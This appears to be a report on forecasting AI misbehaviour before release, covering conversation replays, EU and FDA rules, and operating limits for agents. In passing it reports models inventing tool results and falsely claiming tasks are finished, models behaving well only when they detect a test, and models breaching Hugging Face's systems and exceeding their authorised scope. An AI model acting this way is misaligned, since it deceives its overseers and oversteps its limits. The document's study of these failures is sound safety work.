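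OpenAI also reports that the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which the method predicted would become rarer. With smaller changes included, the method was right in 20 of 27 cases (74%).

OpenAI's usual tests, which collect prompts that made earlier models misbehave, got 7 of the 13 large changes right. This comparison is slightly unfair to the tests, because three of their six misses concerned extremist content, where every model had a perfect score and the tests therefore predicted no change. Only four of the 13 cases involve GPT-5.4. The other nine are retrospective, so the researchers could already have known the outcomes.

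### Whether the forecasts beat simple guesses

The simplest forecast is that a new model will misbehave at the same rate as the last one. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their method would be more accurate than this forecast, but the results didn't support it.

They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. If a forecaster predicts a rate p and K of N sampled replies misbehave, the penalty per reply is

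−[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

The replay had a lower penalty than the old rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average penalty was slightly higher (p = 0.66). The scoring rule gives most weight to common behaviours. The forecast for untrue statements, which was wrong by a factor of 2.5, added more to the replay's penalty than the forecast for calculator hacking did, and cancelled out the whole gain from predicting lies about tools.

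Even when errors are scored as ratios, the replay does no better than assuming the old rates. In the paper's figures for GPT-5.4, both methods have a median error of about 1.5, but the replay's worst error is 21, compared with about 5 for the old rates.

The replay did better when rates changed a lot. It was closer than the old rate for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. Developers most need to know about the large changes, but nobody can tell before release which rates will change that much, and selecting cases with large changes is bound to make a forecast of no change look bad. Anthropic describes a similar weakness in the US government's forecasts of job growth, which have usually got the direction right but added little to what extending past trends would predict.

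Williams and colleagues registered their first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The second set was therefore blind to the outcomes but not made entirely before release. The first set did not significantly outperform either the old rates (p = 0.64) or OpenAI's usual tests (p = 0.13). The second significantly outperformed the usual tests (p = 0.006) but not the old rates (p = 0.20). After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected an error that had made the usual tests look worse than they were. The correction shrank the simulation's lead over those tests (p = 0.047), and the researchers say this final result shouldn't count as confirmation.

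Another advantage of replays over ordinary tests is that models rarely recognise them as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was a test, it classified 5.1% of replays and 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for six sets of ordinary tests. Those six sets would be a poor guide to the later behaviour of a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

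### How much of the error came from changed use

A forecast can go wrong because people ask for different things or because the simulation differs from the real product. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate these two sources of error. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the conversations were the same, any gap between the replay and the real rates had to come from the simulation. They then compared this replay with the original one, which had used conversations from GPT-5.2. Both replays used the same model and simulation, so the difference between them came from the conversations.

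Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5. Even that may overstate the effect of changed use, because each replayed conversation includes the older model's earlier replies as well as the user's messages. If GPT-5.2's replies tended to lead conversations in a different direction, that would count as a change in the conversations even if users wanted the same things. Errors from the simulation and from changed conversations can also partly cancel out, so a forecast may look accurate by luck.

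The factor of 2.5 includes the effect of any new uses that reached ChatGPT during the test, because the second set of conversations came from real users of GPT-5.4. New uses therefore can't have changed the rates of these 20 behaviours very much in that product and period. But the researchers only learned this after release. The forecast came from old conversations, so even if it had matched the real rates perfectly, a developer would have learned nothing from it about uses that the next model might make possible.

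Rates of misbehaviour also varied from week to week while the same model was in use. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although the biggest changes came with new models. OpenAI sometimes changed its instructions to a model after release, so users weren't responsible for all of the variation. The variation is still a reason to replay the most recent conversations, which the team had not done.

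The researchers also searched for kinds of misbehaviour that weren't on their list. They know of only one significant new kind that appeared in ChatGPT between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, calculator hacking, which began with GPT-5.1. A replay would have revealed it before release. For GPT-5.4, they searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kinds. They conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about one reply in 35,000, assuming their search finds anything that appears at least ten times.

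This is encouraging evidence about unlisted failures, which are different from unlisted uses. A replay is well suited to catching new ways a model misbehaves on old requests, such as calculator hacking, but it is much weaker at catching rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

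### Replaying the work of coding agents

An agent's work is harder to replay than a chat because each step depends on files, websites and other software. A developer can't let an unreleased model repeat an old job on live systems, since it might cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues replaced the real tools with a language model that predicts what each tool would have returned. They tried this on about 120,000 jobs that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could use the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to some network services. They then used a second model to try to tell simulated runs from real ones. It mistook simulated runs for real ones 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when the simulator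 had all of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

When the team replayed GPT-5.4's coding-agent jobs through GPT-5.4, the simulated rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones. This shows that the simulation is realistic, but doesn't test how well it predicts a new model's behaviour. The team also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more often in most categories, but the paper doesn't compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's behaviour after release. All the forecasts that were checked against later behaviour concern chat.

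The simulator also works best when the new model does roughly what the old one did. If both run the same command, the simulator can copy the recorded result. The researchers say the original conversation helps less when the new model acts very differently. A large capability gain would probably make such differences more common, so the simulation could become less accurate when a developer most needs it.

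OpenAI's employees aren't typical customers, because they know the company's models well and work on its code. A forecast based on their jobs may predict how OpenAI uses a model internally, but it wouldn't cover the lawyers and salespeople who later took up coding agents.

### What an old mix of uses costs

OpenAI also ran replays on much older conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Users had agreed to share these chats in return for free access. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations.

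By this measure, using conversations that were two to three years old made the average error about 1.4 times as large. That seems a small increase for so long a gap, during which chatbots gained web search, better images and written reasoning. Some of the extra error would remain even if the collection were new, because WildChat's users chose to make their chats public and many of the chats are very short.

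Predictions from old conversations are also much less accurate for some kinds of misbehaviour than the average suggests. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents and tools, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing a tool's results, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

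The figure of 37 probably reflects a few extreme misses. The same post gives an average error of 3.6 for a group of eight behaviours that includes these six. That would be impossible if most errors for the six were near 37 and both averages were calculated in the same way. Even so, the pattern would be expected if how people use AI had changed more than what they ask about. People still ask for insults, stories and medical advice much as they did in 2023, so old chats predict how often a model will respond badly. But those chats contain few long tasks that use tools, so they predict much less about how a model behaves when it has to report on its own work.

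In one exception, replaying old chats revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the same rate as in real use, even though the models originally used in those chats did not do this. Old requests can therefore reveal a new behaviour if the new model has access to its tools during the replay.

Evaluators outside AI companies may have only public collections of conversations, such as WildChat, to work with. Predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models misbehaved less in about 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This helps somewhat in comparing models but isn't enough to support a guarantee about a failure rate.

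### Whether any test included a jump in use

A method that works while use changes slowly may fail when use changes fast, so it matters how fast use was changing during each test. The clearest jump in the ChatGPT records came in April 2025, when OpenAI improved image generation. The conversations in the Deployment Simulation study begin after that jump, in August 2025, and end on March 26, 2026, shortly before OpenAI released its next image model. The study also left out conversations with attached files.

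Over the same months, coding agents spread quickly and people began using them for office work. This was the largest change in how people used AI during the test, but it happened mostly in products that the ChatGPT study excludes. The study's scored forecasts therefore cover a fairly calm period for a fairly settled product.

The outcomes for GPT-5.4 cover only the second and third weeks after its release. The spread of AI writing in medicine showed that people can take a year or more to change what they do with a new tool. If customers discovered a use in the summer that GPT-5.4 had newly made possible, the forecast would have become outdated after the researchers had finished scoring it.

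The WildChat test spanned a large change, from simple chatbots to models that search the web and use other tools. So did the 2023 job ratings, which predate today's coding agents. Old conversations predicted everyday misbehaviour within a factor of two or three but were poor at predicting behaviour linked to agents. The job ratings included programming but greatly underestimated its share of total use. The main surprise in each case did not come from a subject that nobody had thought of.

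That is only limited reassurance, because neither test could have detected such a subject. The WildChat errors involve known kinds of misbehaviour, and the job ratings sort all use into known tasks.

### Scoring a forecast of use

None of these studies asked experts to predict, before a release, what share of use each task would make up. The job ratings come closest, but they cover what AI could speed up and include neither a share of use nor a date. OpenAI did set a numerical goal, for a tenth of ChatGPT's weekly users to try its agent. Peak use was about one-seventeenth of that goal, but a commercial goal is a poor test of how well people can forecast.

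A proper test would be fairly easy to design. Before a release, forecasters could divide all use into named categories, plus one called "anything else", and predict each category's share. After the release, a researcher would multiply each category's actual share by the logarithm of its forecast share, add up the results and reverse the sign. The forecast with the lowest total would be the best, and forecasters would score best on average by stating what they believe.

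Under this rule, anyone who gave "anything else" a share of zero would receive an infinite penalty as soon as one unlisted use appeared. Forecasters would have to estimate m, the share of unlisted use. A developer needs this number for a guarantee, and no existing test measures it. After ten releases, one could check whether unlisted use was typically 2% or 10% when forecasters had predicted 2%.

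The hard part would be deciding which uses belong in "anything else". If the forecasters' categories are vague, almost every use will fit one of them, and the forecast will look accurate without being useful. People who hadn't seen the forecasts would need to read a sample of the conversations and decide whether a tester working from the list would have covered each one. They should also consider the conditions of use. Otherwise, a forecast of "blog post" would count as correct even if an agent wrote and published the post by itself.

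## Written limits on use, and whether they survive new capabilities

Nobody has yet shown that they can predict what share of use new tasks will take, but people who write safety rules still have to describe future use. They can write rules without predicting those shares. A rule can forbid some uses, restrict the conditions in which a system runs, or require the developer to reassess the system when use changes.

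### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

Many duties in the EU's AI Act depend on what a system is for. Software that screens job applicants, for example, counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". Advertisements, instructions and technical documentation all count as evidence of that intention, so a provider can't claim a narrow purpose while its salespeople promise more.

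The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Such misuse doesn't have to be malicious. If Claude Code's intended purpose were programming, planning a holiday with it would qualify.

This definition partly addresses the argument about unlisted uses, because it covers uses that a provider should have foreseen as well as those it listed. Willison described Claude Code as a general agent before Anthropic released Cowork, so a regulator could reasonably have called office work foreseeable. The definition also mentions other systems, so it covers dangerous combinations of tools. But it sets no numerical limit on how common unlisted uses may become, which a guarantee needs.

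A "substantial modification" is a change to a system after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment", the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. Adding a new tool might meet this definition, but the provider makes no change to the system when customers start using the same software differently.

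In that case, the customer may take on the provider's duties. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with Copilot, its AI assistant, and someone at a company does it anyway. The company might then become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. A lawyer interviewed for the article calls this a potential "massive time bomb". The EU has since postponed the duties for most such systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

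White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticizes the Act for leaving unclear whose intention defines a system's purpose. Article 3 names the provider, but the question is still difficult in the Copilot example because the employer becomes a provider by giving the system a new purpose.

### What the Code of Practice asks providers to assume

ChatGPT and similar systems have no single intended purpose, and the Act defines a general-purpose system as one that can serve many. Providers of the most capable models can follow the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* describes the Code as a voluntary way to comply with the Act.

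A provider that signs the Code gives the EU's AI Office a report by the time it releases a model. In the report, the provider describes how it expects people to use the model, what it has assumed about the products that will include it, and why it considers the risks acceptable. It must also state the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification "would no longer hold".

A well-written list of such conditions would leave a specification imprecise rather than obsolete. For the always-on agents, a provider could write that its justification holds as long as chains of more than ten tasks make up less than 2% of episodes. Anyone monitoring use would then know when the justification had expired. But a provider could also write that the justification expires "if use changes significantly", which would be almost useless to a monitor.

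The Code also requires a safety margin that accounts for how accurate similar past assessments were. For a provider that relies on replayed conversations, OpenAI's results for GPT-5.4 would suggest a margin between a factor of 1.5 (the median error) and a factor of 21 (the worst error).

Providers must test a model with the tools and software that match its expected use. Expected use includes the kinds of products that others have built on similar models, if the provider knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model. A company that plans to release only a chatbot may have to test its model as a coding agent, because other companies already sell coding agents. The rule can't require tests with a kind of product that nobody has built or planned.

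After release, the provider must update its report if it has good reason to believe that its justification no longer holds. The European Commission's examples include access to new tools, a significant change in use and a serious incident. If the provider deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. If users cause the change, the provider has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of it to finish the assessment. During that time, people are exposed to a use that nobody has tested.

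Providers must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. A use that doubles every quarter, as sales outreach did on Anthropic's API, would grow fourfold in that time, just within the fivefold growth allowed in the earlier worked example.

However, a provider can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" haven't changed. Affordances are what a model's setup allows it to do, such as use tools. The exemption doesn't mention use, so if customers gave an unchanged agent more freedom, a provider might conclude that no update was due. A strict regulator could still count reduced human oversight as a change in affordances. The duty to respond to changes in use would also still apply, but only once the provider had noticed the change.

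### Medical software: approving changes in advance

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medical device, it can also approve a plan for later changes to the device. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI software two years later. The plan describes each intended change, how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and its possible benefits and risks. A manufacturer that follows the plan doesn't need new approval for each change.

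For example, the maker of software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The company could promise to release the new version only if it still detects at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The FDA would know in advance the minimum test result required for release, but not how the new version would work.

These plans handle capability gains well when the purpose stays the same. The FDA's guidance advises manufacturers to keep planned changes within the device's intended use, so the stroke software couldn't start diagnosing tumours under its old plan. But the plan doesn't stop a doctor from using the unchanged software for another purpose.

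Developers of general-purpose models could borrow the practice of agreeing on tests before they know the results. A developer might commit to rerunning a set of tests whenever it gives an agent a new tool, and to withholding the tool if the agent exceeds a stated failure rate. This would have worked for OpenAI's always-on agents, because OpenAI knew it would release them. A developer can't schedule tests this way for a use that its customers will invent.

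### Driving automation: conditions instead of journeys

Makers of self-driving cars specify an operational design domain. SAE International, which publishes vehicle standards, defines it as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system" is meant to function. These can include road type, speed, weather and time of day. A maker might limit a robotaxi to driving below 45 miles per hour on city streets in dry weather.

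The robotaxi's specification does not list journeys, so it does not go out of date when a passenger rides to a wedding or a hospital, or when a shop uses the car to deliver flowers. A list is unnecessary because the danger of a journey depends mostly on the road, the traffic and the weather, and very little on its purpose.

An agent's operating limits similarly specify its tools, data, permitted actions and running time. But an agent's purpose matters more than a car's. Limits that let an agent send email allow it to send a fraudulent invoice as well as an invitation. Agents therefore need a safeguard against deliberate misuse in addition to operating limits.

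Stopping safely can also be harder for an agent than for a car. If it starts to rain, the most automated cars must be able to stop somewhere safe without a driver's help. An agent that reaches its time limit halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave them in a worse state than if it had carried on. A developer who limits running time also has to specify how the agent should undo or hand over unfinished work.

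### What triggers a new evaluation

AI companies also set rules for themselves. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 12 companies that have published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks from their models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all rely mainly on capability thresholds, but they differ in what else prompts a new evaluation:

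| Framework | Change in capability | Change in use | Release or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes | Yes, if people rely heavily on a system that has access to sensitive assets | Reports every three to six months |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes | Only if OpenAI changes how it offers the model | Before release |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes | Large-scale internal use, for some capability levels | Before release, if the model has reached a critical level |

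Anthropic's policy has the clearest trigger based on use. Its table of risks has the heading "Capability or usage threshold", and one row covers systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have some capacity to act autonomously and deceive people. A model with that capacity could cross the threshold without any capability gain if a company's staff began to rely on it more and give it more access.

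Anthropic publishes regular reports at a set interval, according to AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports, external review*. A fixed schedule can catch gradual changes that nobody would report individually, such as the near-doubling of Claude Code's longest turns. It can also create unnecessary paperwork when little has changed, or lead to rushed tests after large changes. Anthropic (2026) says it once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months.

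OpenAI's framework covers new features and other significant changes to how the company offers an existing model. It would cover the always-on agents, but not a customer's decision to give an unchanged agent more freedom. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and after every three months of further training.

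Even a capability threshold can depend on assumptions about use. In February 2026, safety experts accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model hadn't shown. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) revisits the dispute after a July incident in which OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reportedly worked independently for days. A short test can miss this ability because how long a model works on its own depends partly on how long its operators let it run.

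The Hugging Face breach happened during OpenAI's internal testing, so it also exposed a weakness in evaluating models just before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI decided to rewrite its framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

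Anthropic says that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead. This approach is more adaptable than a fixed test, but it relies more on the judgment of whoever assesses the argument.

### Three specifications from before agents

Suppose a developer wrote three alternative specifications for a chatbot in January 2023, before ChatGPT could use outside tools. One lists tasks, one lists harms and one sets operating limits.

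A list of tasks written in 2023 might include writing code, drafting emails, planning trips and answering questions. Most of what people did with agents three years later would still fit those headings. But the list would not have covered the conditions of use, such as whether a person or an agent sends the email. The failure rates measured in 2023 would no longer apply, and the developer could not have learned this from the list. The list would also have omitted meta-work, which is building tools to track agents.

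A list of harms would have stayed useful for longer. The European Commission's Code names four that every provider must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* groups its risk tiers under the same four. The Hugging Face breach a year later raised concerns about both cyberattacks and loss of control, so testers needed no new category for it. These lists last because people fear cyberattacks for the same reasons even when a new tool can carry them out.

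A developer can sometimes rule out a harm without knowing how people will use a model. If experts who try hard can't get the model to help with a weapon, it doesn't matter whether one user in a thousand or one in ten will ask. Anthropic notes that an early argument against the risk of sabotage by AI systems can similarly "rely heavily on capability limitations". But a capability gain can remove those limitations. Once the model can help with a weapon, the developer depends on safeguards, and it then matters how many people try to get past them.

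The list of harms would also have been wrong about likelihood and would have missed smaller accidents. Deleting someone's wedding photos or emailing the wrong customer isn't among the Code's four harms. The Code also lists wider risks for providers to consider, such as those to privacy and economic security, but these categories are too broad for a tester to measure a failure rate.

The operating limits might have been that the chatbot exchanges text with one person, has no tools and stops after each reply. They would have covered conversations on any subject. OpenAI introduced plugins two months later. A developer doing the same under these limits would have had to change them deliberately, so it would have known the exact day its old test results stopped being enough.

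Some of the conditions would still have changed without the developer's knowledge. People could paste code written by the chatbot into a terminal and run it without reading it, so a text-only limit wouldn't have confined the effects to text. A developer that sells access to its model through an API also can't enforce limits on what outside software, such as OpenClaw, does with the model's answers.

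### The case for operating limits

Many agents already run under limits. In its February 2026 study of agents, Anthropic estimated that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But some customers may review an agent's work in ways that Anthropic can't observe.

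Only 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, so requiring users to approve those calls seems to add little burden. At 40 calls per session, approving every call would mean 40 interruptions per session, while approving only irreversible calls would mean an average of one interruption every three sessions. Users could ignore the other calls or check them afterwards.

This limit also provides evidence about r, the failure rate on unlisted uses, because it applies to every task. OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the test cases where it should have. If another agent did equally well and made irreversible calls at the average rate, at most 2.6% of its sessions would include an irreversible action that nobody had approved (40 × 0.008 × 0.08).

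If only those actions count as failures, r is at most 0.026, and the developer in the earlier worked example could allow about 2% of use to be unlisted, rather than 0.05%. The calculation combines figures from different companies and products, so it shows how much such a limit could help but doesn't measure any real agent's performance.

It also assumes that unlisted uses are no riskier than average. An agent that emails customers all day might make ten times as many irreversible calls. In that case r could be as high as 0.26, and the allowed share of unlisted use would fall to about 0.2%, which is still four times what the developer could allow without the limit.

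### When a system doesn't keep to its limits

Operating limits reduce risk only if the system keeps to them. On September 28, 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its leading model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI had authorised. OpenAI could easily have written down what the model was allowed to do, but that document would not have described how the model behaved.

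This problem affects the failure rate on each use, f(x), and can arise even if the mix of uses never changes. It may also affect many tasks at once. If an agent stops respecting its permissions, the developer can no longer rely on them for email or coding, whereas if a list of tasks is wrong about email, the test results for coding may still hold.

How well an agent keeps to its limits can also depend on how many tasks people give it, as it did with OpenAI's always-on agents. A developer should therefore limit how long an agent runs as well as what it may do, and should test the agent on runs up to that time limit.

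Software outside the model can enforce some limits, so they don't depend on whether the model follows them. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI tightened permissions, network access and the isolation of its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). But the breach happened in a test that was supposed to be contained, so external limits can fail too. They can also be expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring, now mandatory for its most capable training runs, adds about 20% to computing costs, according to The Next Web.

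The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra also counts in favour of operating limits. OpenAI found the problem in testing, before the public had access to the model, and without having to predict what customers would do with it. A developer can test whether an agent stays within its permissions on any set of difficult tasks. The result is less certain for tasks very different from those tested, but the tester still knows what counts as a failure.

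### Tight limits also block useful work

If Anthropic had restricted Claude Code to software projects, nobody could have used it to recover wedding photos or risked destroying them that way. But the restriction would also have blocked much of the writing and data analysis that grew to 20% of sessions by April 2026, and Anthropic might never have discovered the demand that led it to build Cowork.

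Requiring people to approve every action is also costly. If each approval takes 30 seconds, 40 approvals take 20 minutes, which costs $20 at $60 an hour. For the $100 job in the earlier example, this raises the success rate needed for delegation to break even from 43% to 57%. Approving only irreversible actions would take about ten seconds per session on average and barely change that rate. A badly chosen limit could therefore delay a useful application until models become much more reliable.

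People may also stop reading the requests they approve. On Anthropic's API, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, where approving each step is less practical. Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily improving safety. It recommends asking whether a person can monitor an agent and intervene when it matters. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from looser rules, but its data on how experienced users supervise Claude Code support the argument.

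A developer can reduce the downside by setting different limits for different customers. For instance, it might let an agent delete files in a backed-up folder but require approval elsewhere. The agent could then recover the wedding photos from a copy of the drive without having permission to change the original.
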